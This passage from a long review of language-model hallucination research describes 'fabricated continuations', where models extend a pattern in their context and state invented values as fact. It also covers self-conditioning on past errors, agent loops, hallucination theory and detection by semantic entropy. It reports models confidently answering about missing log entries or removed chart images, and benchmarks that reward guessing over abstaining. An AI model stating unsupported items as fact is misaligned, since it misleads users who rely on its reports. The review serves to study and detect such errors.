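Forgetting makes the difference larger. If all the old observations together count for at most about 8 new ones, as Gupta and colleagues found for one model, a typical record of games would move the odds by only about 8%, however long it was. Eight orderly lines of the log would still multiply the odds by 100 million. A model with a short effective memory could therefore miss the player's habit but predict the log's next reading with near certainty.

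The two patterns also require different computations. To estimate the player's habits, a model has to combine small pieces of evidence from the whole record, but it can find the step of 4 by comparing two neighbouring lines. Adding more text makes the first task harder but not the second. The declining scores in LEAPS are therefore compatible with a strong tendency to continue obvious patterns, though Yen and colleagues didn't test this directly.

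### Rules based on too little evidence

Yen and colleagues also describe GPT-OSS-120B adopting a false rule too quickly in a market task with 128,000 tokens of input. In its written reasoning, the model suggested that the value to predict was the last number in each list of data. It checked two examples, which both fitted, then applied the rule to the question without checking the rest and chose the wrong answer.

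This is closer to the explanations that models invented for random series in the study by Ishikawa and colleagues than to a fabricated continuation, since the context as a whole didn't follow the rule. Yen and colleagues present it as an example and don't report how often it happened. They also found that thinking models often did worse than their base models, partly because of such oversimplified rules and partly because they reached the limit on reasoning length. Raising that limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought little or no further improvement.

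The same shortcut could be harmful in the log, even though the rule there is real. A model could compare two lines, correctly conclude that the readings rise by 4, and calculate the answer, but it would have no reason to check whether entry 287 is there.

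## When the pattern is the model's own earlier output

Once a model writes an answer, that answer becomes part of its context. Suppose a user asks for a clean copy of the log, and the model fills the gap with the line "Entry 287: 1261". If the user then asks for the reading of entry 287, the model can copy it from that line. The number's only support is still the model's own invention, but on a strict reading of the third condition the second answer is not fabricated, because the context now contains the item. Text that the model wrote should therefore count as support only if something else backs it up.

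The model's own output can also strengthen a pattern. In the worked example of Bayesian updating, three fitting readings bring the rule's probability to 0.5. If the model then writes the fourth reading itself by sampling from its probabilities, it has a 55% chance of writing the expected item, which raises the rule's probability to 0.909, and a 45% chance of writing something else, which lowers it to zero. The rule's average probability is still 0.5, and Falck and colleagues tested for this absence of drift.

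If the program always picks the most probable token, the model writes the expected item every time. After three such items, it gives the rule a probability of 0.999, although it has received no new evidence from outside. A model could avoid this by discounting its own output as evidence, but pre-training does little to teach this, because almost none of the training text is the model's own output.

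### Literal loops

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this feedback in a model with 750 million parameters. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities then rose almost steadily until they levelled off. They rose even for strings of random tokens, but faster for sentences that had a high probability to begin with. Always picking the most probable token tends to produce such sentences, so the output is especially prone to loops.

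In one sample, the model repeated that a lunar crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands. Consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text that the model learned from. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model uses a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words last time, which is what an induction head does.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, offer a different explanation, that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain. One of their prompts introduces a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, for the model to complete. Small models tended to repeat items, while larger ones in the same family repeated less and invented more. Selecting tokens more randomly broke some loops but also produced more invented items. The two explanations are compatible, since uncertainty could start a loop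 and feedback could keep it going. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that several distinct mechanisms sustain repetition. Duan and colleagues found that before a reasoning model enters a loop, it typically produces a burst of sentences re-examining its work.

A loop counts as a fabricated continuation when the repetition determines the next item and the task requires a different one, as with the extra copies of "apple" in Chroma's tests. The crater sentence doesn't count, because the model was only continuing a text. The extra Olympic colours are false and unmarked, but they don't count either, because the list makes another colour likely without determining which one.

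### Repeated actions

An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, so that it can take an action, see the result and choose the next one. Its earlier actions usually stay in its context. Pipis and colleagues studied a simple version of this by training small transformers on walks through a graph, in which the walker looks for a goal and sometimes backtracks. When a similar decision came up again, the models tended to choose the action they had favoured before, which led to loops at low temperatures.

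Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar tendency in an agent that played *Pokémon Blue* using software built around the model by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The context held the agent's actions and its summaries of earlier play. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal and gives no counts.

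The same agent spent many hours looking for an item called TEA, which appears only in a later remake of the game. *Gemini 2.5* attributes this to knowledge of other Pokémon games, so the expectation didn't come from a pattern in the context.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested the habit more systematically. They ran three models in a maze and seven other environments, including household tasks, online shopping and games. They compared keeping the full history, keeping only the latest six rounds, and cutting the history back to one round whenever it reached 12. The table gives scores out of 100.

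| Model | Maze, full history | Maze, latest 6 rounds | All 8 tasks, full history | All 8 tasks, latest 6 rounds | All 8 tasks, periodic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 74.0 | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 79.7 | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0 | 82.0 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Every model scored worst on average with the full history, although on the household and shopping tasks GPT-4o-mini did better with it than with the latest six rounds. When summaries of the deleted rounds were added, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.8, almost the same as with deletion alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing old text.

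Wan and colleagues attribute the problem to the model imitating its earlier replies. As a model wrote a reply, each token attended heavily to tokens at about the same place in its earlier replies. Attention to these replies grew as the context did, while attention to the environment's messages stayed fairly stable. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't establish a cause on its own. Their training results provide somewhat better evidence. When they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it chose with a short history, this kind of attention fell by about 11% and the average score with periodic cuts rose to 72.5. The same training raised Llama's score only from 59.2 to 59.8.

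A repeated move in a maze is not a fabricated continuation, because it doesn't state anything. An agent's report that "the north door is locked" would meet all four conditions for one if the agent repeated it for the twenty-first time after somebody had unlocked the door. None of these studies counts such reports. The agent company Manus advises developers to vary an agent's context so that the agent doesn't settle into a pattern.

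### Replies that outlast a correction

Something similar happens in ordinary conversations when a user adds or corrects a fact. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split problems into parts and gave them to models over several turns. In one version, each turn added information, while in the other, the user later corrected wrong values from the first turn.

They then looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer, using only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the correct information at once. GPT-4o, acting as judge, traced 70 to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies, which were either wrong or misleading in light of the new facts. The final reply was usually very similar to the one before it, to about the same degree whether the conversation ended in a right or a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues conclude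 that models keep their earlier reasoning whether it is good or bad.

These percentages depend on the judgement of another model, which may label an earlier reply as the cause only because it resembles the final one. The comparison with a single prompt still shows that the model being tested could solve the problems.

Suppose a user corrects a price, but the model keeps stating the old, now incorrect total as fact. Whether this is a fabricated continuation depends on whether the model's earlier replies form a pattern. Ten replies with the same total do, but a single reply hardly does.

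### A history of wrong sums

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how a model's past errors affect its later answers. The researchers gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the knowledge the model needed, so it only had to carry out the plan.

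Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. Carried-over mistakes alone don't explain this drop, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

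Either the longer context or the errors in it may have made the task harder. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone reduced it. With histories of the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

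A model that noticed the old errors and corrected the total would also lose credit. This is unlikely to explain the result, because even the largest models in a related test couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn without written reasoning.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but past errors still affected them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of their context, which may be another wrong total after many wrong ones.

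Most such errors probably aren't fabricated continuations. A history of wrong totals makes another error more likely, but it doesn't predict a particular number unless the errors follow a rule. The consistent wrong labels that Halawi and colleagues used did predict a particular answer.

### What reduced the effect of past errors

Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue the context, and that each turn gets a fresh start because the software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, presumably apart from the latest total, which the model needs. Ordinary models told to reason step by step still got worse as errors increased,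 so writing out steps wasn't enough by itself.

Prompting the models to check their earlier work had mixed results. When they also reasoned step by step, the Gemma3 models did better in the early turns, but the checks filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B, and the shorter the history, the longer the model went without a mistake. Truncation both removes old errors and shortens the context, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The method also works only because each new total depends on just the previous total and the new word. Answering a question about entry 150 of a log may require a line that truncation would delete.

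Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated agent failures on three more realistic benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping). They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct in these tasks is subjective.

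### One wrong number in a counter

A planted error can also predict an exact next item. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records one at a time, with thinking off. For each record, the model wrote a running count of the records processed, then a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

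The error rates of these parts differed widely when scored separately. The counter was correct in all 8,000 lines across 20 runs. The error rate for the code and the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. For duplicates, it rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterward, partly because the later duplicates were further from their originals.

At about step 100, Serval added 10 to one counter value in the model's history, changing 101 to 111, for example. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high when checked 16 to 20 steps later. This meets all four conditions. The counter goes up by one each time, so the pattern predicts 112 after 111. The true count is 102, but the model writes 112 without comment.

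The result also changes how to interpret the perfect counter, because adding one to the previous number gives the right answer only until something disturbs the count. Serval points out another explanation besides a general habit of continuing patterns. The task required the model to carry the count forward, so the model may have treated its last value as authoritative.

Inserting a block of irrelevant text before every record made the counter fail in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on the codes and sums. Another experiment repeated this for 200 steps and tested whether a reminder of the true count would help.

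| Text added before each record | Runs with a counter error, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant block only | 15 |
| Irrelevant block and the last correct count | 0 |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 |

A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the counter failed, 8 stayed correct for at least five steps after the reminder, but 4 of these later went wrong again. The reminders came from the experimenter's software, which always had the true count. A real agent may have no such source. These results all come from one small model and a very simple counter.

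### When an old error is useful information

Deleting or correcting errors in an agent's history may prevent further errors, but it also removes a useful record if the mistake changed a file or a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* by editing histories without undoing the mistake itself.

One experiment used 319 saved situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the score was the percentage of the next few unfinished or wrongly filled entries that ended up correct. A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value lowered the score from 50% to 44%.

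The rewritten history probably did harm because it presented the work as finished. It contained the right value, so it should have helped if the models had mainly copied values they could see. The two edits also differed in other ways, such as whether the value appeared in a user's message or in the agent's own action. Most runs reached their 24-step limit, which may also have affected the scores.

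Other models had produced the saved histories, so the experiment doesn't measure how a model responds to its own mistakes. But it does limit how far the running-totals result generalizes. In that task, a wrong total existed only in the conversation, so nothing else needed fixing once the history was clean.

### Do long contexts simply make everything worse?

Agents get worse as they have more to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions for 15 kinds of task the same while increasing the material in the agent's environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The success rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3% for GPT-5.2-Medium and from 96.0% to 14.7% for Claude-4.5-Opus, although at 256,000 tokens the material no longer fit in Claude's context window.

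This doesn't show how much of the loss comes from length alone. Agents given more material had more to search, and up to about 96,000 tokens they generally took more steps, which added more of their own output to the context. Zeng and colleagues found that beyond that point, agents searched a smaller share of the material.

To rule out context length as an explanation, an experiment has to change the model's earlier output while keeping the context the same length. Only some of the studies do this.

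| Study | What changed | Length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, planted errors | Share of wrong totals | Yes |
| Serval, planted count | One number in the history | Yes |
| Pakhomov and colleagues, edited histories | Account of an earlier mistake | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, split problems | One prompt or several turns | No |
| Wan and colleagues, shortened histories | Number of earlier rounds | No |
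| *Gemini 2.5*, Pokémon | Nothing, since it was an observation | No |

Repeating a sentence, as Xu and colleagues did, also lengthens the context, but a general decline in performance with length would not make that particular sentence steadily more probable. Length is therefore not the whole explanation, at least in short histories. Serval's main runs never exceeded about 24,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length at which the Pokémon agent began to favour old actions. That agent may have been imitating itself or losing track of a very long game, and the observation is consistent with both.

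## How this differs from not knowing a fact

The best-known theories of hallucination concern knowledge gaps, which are facts that the model didn't learn in training and that are missing from its context. An error caused by a knowledge gap can look just like a fabricated continuation to a user, since both are specific, plausible and unsupported. But a model may fabricate a continuation even when it has all the information it needs to answer correctly, and in that case supplying more facts may not help.

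### Facts that appear only once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower limit on how often a pre-trained model makes up arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can predict. One of its examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that never saw the post cannot work out what she ate.

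The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 posts about people's lunches, and 500 of them report a fact that appears in no other post. If so many facts turn up only once, there must be many more that the sample missed. Turing's estimate is that about half of all new posts will report something the model hasn't seen. To match real text, a calibrated model has to give about half of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so about half of the lunches it describes will be invented. In general:

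hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The theorem does not cover many model errors. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a pre-trained model to be wrong about facts that follow from rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523. They also see no clear statistical argument for errors about a document in the prompt, because comparing the output with the document would reveal them. The claim that the log gives 1261 for entry 287 is an error of this second kind.

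*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their more general theorem uses the model to classify statements as valid or invalid. Tested on an equal mix of true statements and errors, the model classifies a statement as valid if it assigns that statement a high enough probability. Its error rate when it writes text is at least twice its error rate as a classifier, apart from small corrections. For birthdays it has never seen, the model classifies no better than chance and is wrong half the time, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

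This theorem also covers errors that are not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. The thinking model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model being poor at the task.

None of this means that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a table of known answers could abstain on everything else. Other theoretical work proves that every model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. However, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the total probability of those inputs can be made as small as we like, given enough good training data and a suitable training method.

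### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Developers train models further after pre-training, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

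"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so answering raises a model's score on average only if its chance of being right is above 90%.

Rewards for guessing could also encourage fabricated continuations. If a test only asks about things that are in the document, a model never gains by saying that something is missing. A confidence target might not help. In the worked example of Bayesian updating, six fitting items raised the probability of the expected item to 0.999. A model that takes this as its chance of being right will answer "1261" whether the target is 50% or 90%. The target would discourage this answer only if the grader counted "the log has no entry 287" as correct and deducted nine points for answering "1261".

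### Internal signs of knowing

A model can carry information about whether it can recall facts about an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if every answer was wrong.

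They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal vectors into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. These features were clearest in the middle layers. One feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men".

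To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model answered questions about 100 unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model made up facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

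The "unknown" feature also made the later heads that normally retrieve facts about an entity attend less to its name. The feature therefore seems to affect both whether the model answers and how well it recalls the facts.

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a related circuit that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The circuit produces a refusal by default, and features for known entities suppress that refusal. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often happen when something wrongly suppresses it. Recognizing an entity doesn't guarantee correct recall. In the post's experiments, Gemma answered in Arabic that the Eiffel Tower was in Dubai, even though the recognition features still worked.

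These signals concern names and facts from training, so they may not help with a missing log entry such as "Entry 287", which a model couldn't know from training. The model needs a signal that the entry is absent from the context, and neither study looked for one. Hundreds of similar lines might also make the missing entry seem familiar and so suppress the refusal, but this is speculation.

### Errors despite knowledge

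A model that gives a wrong answer may still know the right one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked a model each question six times, after three correctly answered examples. They counted the fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong.

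They then asked the known questions again in four new settings and recorded how often each model got them wrong. The table gives the range of these error rates across the three models for two sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Text before the question | TriviaQA, wrong (%) | Natural Questions, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Request in the voice of some persona | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
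| Story about a weak student, with typos | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| Three questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

Some errors occurred even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox. Wrong answers in the context reduced accuracy the most. They were plausible substitutes, such as helium for the element with the symbol H, and didn't follow a rule that would predict the next one. The result therefore shows that errors in the context can override knowledge, but it doesn't directly measure fabricated continuations.

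Errors on facts the model had were also easier to correct. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text, which corrected 9 to 51% of these errors but only 0.8 to 3.2% of the errors on facts the model lacked. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were selected, because the model had just answered the known ones correctly six times. Still, the result shows that an instruction can sometimes recover a fact the model has but can hardly ever supply one it lacks.

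Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, calculated the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then added this difference to its activations as it answered. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA facts, compared with 5 to 7% of the errors on missing ones. Since the method adds no outside information, the larger effect on known facts supports the distinction between getting a known fact wrong and not knowing it. The corrections to supposedly missing facts suggest that a model sometimes knows a fact it failed to give in six attempts.

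### Confident errors

Many methods for detecting hallucinations look for uncertainty, assuming that a model is uncertain when it doesn't know a fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured how confident models were when they got known facts wrong. It used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers.

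Even with the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers on each measure, between 10 and 40% of the errors still counted as confident. In later experiments in *HACK*, which used more natural prompts, the range was 9 to 43%.

The confident errors weren't just noise. The researchers asked the same questions in the voice of a child and in the story about a weak student. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the overlap between the confident errors in the two settings was 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of errors of the same size. (Overlap here is the number of shared errors divided by the number that occurred in either setting.)

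Instruction training seems to make confidence less informative. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Methods that abstain when confidence is low missed many of these errors.

A long pattern should also produce confident errors, but the confident errors here came from prompts with only one worked example, so a pattern in the answers can't have caused them. High confidence in a wrong answer is therefore not enough to identify a fabricated continuation.

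### Context cues and frequent associations

Two studies from 2025 come closer to explaining fabricated continuations, because in both, something in the prompt makes a particular wrong answer more likely. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put one irrelevant sentence before a factual prompt. When asked for the original language of a film called *A Secret*, Llama-3 8B answered "French". When the prompt began with the statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic, the model answered "Japanese".

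Cheng and colleagues combined 27,600 factual prompts with up to 3,900 irrelevant sentences each. Adding an irrelevant sentence changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's. Llama-3's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, so many of the changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 was affected about as often as the smaller one.

The researchers examined 500 candidate answers that had become likely only after they added the irrelevant sentence. Of these, 71% followed a rule: each was the right type of answer for the question and drew on a fact about something in that sentence. For example, "Japanese" is a language, as the question requires, and Honda is a Japanese company.

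Inside the model, the answer suggested by the question competed with the one suggested by the added sentence. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases where Llama-3 had given the answer suggested by the added sentence, and blocked the flow of information from that sentence in two of the model's layers. In 465 cases, the model switched to an answer suggested by the question. That answer wasn't necessarily correct, but the experiment shows that the added sentence had caused many of the original changes in the model's answers.

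These errors show that context can determine which wrong answer a model gives. For another film, *A Hunting Accident*, the model answered "Japanese" after a sentence about a Toyota, "Italian" after one about an opera composer, and "English" with no added sentence. These errors aren't fabricated continuations, because a single added sentence isn't a regular pattern.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to associations the model learned in training. In one of its examples, the text describes a successful singer born in New York who never watched *The Lion King*, and breaks off after "El". The name should be Elvis Crespo, but the model writes "Elton John", who wrote songs for *The Lion King* but wasn't born in New York.

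They measure the association between an answer and a set of words in the prompt like this:

association = log (probability of the answer when the prompt contains the words ÷ its overall probability)

If the words contribute independently, their associations with each answer add up, and the model favours the answer with the larger total. When the wrong answer has a much stronger association than the right one, the model makes a confident error. When both associations are weak, as with a rare fact, the choice is close to random. Sun and colleagues present this as an intuitive way to unify the causes of hallucination, not as a proof that they are all the same.

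### Four combinations

*HACK* (Simhi et al.) sorts errors by the model's knowledge and confidence. Fabricated continuations are more usefully sorted by whether the right answer is available to the model and whether a pattern in the context points to a different one. An answer is available if the model has learned it, can read it in the context or can work it out.

The table gives an example of each combination. The entries on confidence and remedies are partly predictions, because no study has tested all four under the same conditions.

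| | Greenland's national animal | A sum after 32 others whose answers count up from 1 | Adam Kalai's birthday | What the instrument read for the missing entry 287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer available | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pattern points elsewhere | No | Yes | No | Possibly, if the true reading broke the pattern |
| Typical error | "Arctic fox" | "33" | A different date each time | "1261", stated as a reading |
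| Likely cause | Wording disturbs recall | The pattern outweighs the sum | The fact is too rare in training | The reading is missing and the pattern suggests one |
| Confidence | Sometimes high | Probably high | Usually low | Probably high |
| Question asked alone | Usually right | Right, if the model can do the sum | Still wrong | No basis for 1261 |
| Remedy | Rephrase the question | Remove the pattern or ask for written working | Supply the date or abstain | Find another record or abstain |

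Asking the question without the context is the most informative comparison. A question about a log makes no sense without the log, so the equivalent comparison is to keep the entry numbers and replace the readings with irregular ones.

### The case for a separate kind of error

The argument for treating fabricated continuations as a separate kind of error has four premises:

1. A model can fabricate a continuation when the right answer is available to it.
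2. The pattern determines which wrong answer it gives.
3. Removing the pattern removes the error, even though the model has learned nothing new.
4. Errors caused by a knowledge gap don't behave this way.

The best evidence that a model can have the right answer available and still continue a pattern comes from OLMo3. For a short stretch of its training, it continued the count instead of correctly answering sums it could do shortly before and after. The evidence is weaker for long documents because the tests that included exceptions to the pattern mostly measured copying.

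GPT-J's results with consistently wrong labels show that a pattern can determine which wrong answer a model gives. If the same is true of the log, the model's answer for entry 287 should change from 1261 to 1547 when the readings rise by 5 per entry instead of 4.

It is less certain whether removing the pattern removes the error. Switching off GPT-J's false induction heads undid less than half of the harm from wrong labels, and Cheng and colleagues' blocking experiment changed fewer than half of the answers. Both interventions probably removed only part of the pattern's influence.

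Errors from missing knowledge seem to differ from errors caused by a pattern. DeepSeek-V3 had no pattern to follow when it gave three wrong birthdays, and the instruction to be factual corrected very few errors on facts the models lacked. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time because its training data repeated a falsehood. A consistent, confident error is therefore weak evidence that a pattern caused it, unless the error changes when the pattern does.

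Not knowing a fact and continuing a pattern can cause different errors, even if the same formula describes both. Kalai and colleagues' general theorem applies to any error, and Sun and colleagues explain all errors by competing associations. But adding Kalai's birthday to the training data should help a model answer questions about his birthday, while it would do nothing for a model that can already subtract 60 from 68 but writes the next number in a count instead.

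### Is a missing entry just another knowledge gap?

The objection is harder to answer for missing entries than for sums. Nobody can tell from the log what the instrument read for entry 287, so the model has a knowledge gap in the ordinary sense. Perhaps it would have guessed even without the pattern, as it does with birthdays, and the pattern only determined which number it guessed.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, provides some evidence for this view. It reports that models respond to these concepts much as they do to rare ones. A question about a missing entry could trigger the same tendency to answer.

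When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a similar failure in its earlier model o3. OpenAI had removed the images from a set of questions about charts, and o3 still gave confident answers most of the time, while GPT-5 rarely did. No series of earlier items pointed o3 to a particular answer, so a model doesn't need a pattern to answer questions about something that isn't there.

However, the objection applies only to what the instrument read, not to what the log contains. If a model answers "1261" when asked about the log's contents, the right answer was available but the pattern suggested a different one, as with the sum. o3 also had a right answer available, that there was no image, but it had no pattern to continue.

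The objection also doesn't apply to exceptions to the pattern. The log lists 702 as the reading for entry 150, so a model that answers 713 is not filling in a missing reading.

The objection may still be partly right about missing entries. A habit of guessing could explain why the model gives a number at all, while the pattern explains why it gives 1261. The pattern might also make the model less likely to abstain, because it makes a blind guess seem almost certain. If so, models should abstain less often when a log is regular than when its readings are irregular, with the same entry missing from both. If they abstain equally often, the pattern affects only which number they guess.

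## Detecting that an answer came from the pattern

A user who sees the answer "1261" can't tell whether the model copied it from the log or extended the pattern. Many automatic detectors look for signs of uncertainty, which worked well in older systems. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained a small network to describe tables in sentences. Its sentences were faithful to the table 99.0% of the time in the 5% with the lowest average uncertainty, and 41.3% of the time in the 5% with the highest. Fabricated continuations are hard to detect this way because a long regular log makes the model more certain of the expected item.

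### Token probability and repeated samples

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigned to its answer. An application can flag every answer whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.8. But a model should assign a high probability both to 1257 for entry 286, which it can copy, and to 1261 for entry 287, which it can compute from the pattern, so a threshold can't separate them.

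Asking the model again doesn't help much either. If it gives 1261 a probability of 0.97, ten independent samples will all be 1261 about 74% of the time (0.97^10), and exactly nine will be 1261 another 23% of the time. At a probability of 0.999, which the worked example of Bayesian updating reached after six items that fit the pattern, all ten agree 99% of the time. The samples come from the same model and the same log, so their agreement reflects the probability the model gives the item, not whether the log contains it.

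### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a better measure of disagreement between samples. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a program calculates it over exact wordings, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers, and the model looks less certain than it is. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first:

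1. The model answers the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and scales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. The program computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups c of P(c) × ln P(c))

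If a model's developer hides its probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace P(c). Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of nine to one gives 0.33, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

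The method is meant to detect wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which means they change with the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a different one. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. They also withheld the passages that came with some questions, because models given the passages made too few errors to study, and they left out a set of deliberately unanswerable questions. Their results therefore don't cover questions about a line missing from a document.

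If nearly every sample for entry 287 was 1261, semantic entropy would be close to zero. It would be more useful if the samples differed. The entropy would be 0.69 if half the samples were 1261 and the other half said that the log has no such entry, or if the samples for entry 150 were split evenly between 702 and 713. If the readings were irregular, the model's answers would probably vary and the entropy would rise. Semantic entropy should therefore work worst on the most regular logs.

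*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that even a high semantic entropy score can't distinguish a failure to pass information through the network from a knowledge gap. Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation because it needs many answers to each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes an estimator that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, but using fewer samples doesn't help when they agree on a wrong answer.

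### Errors that every sample repeats

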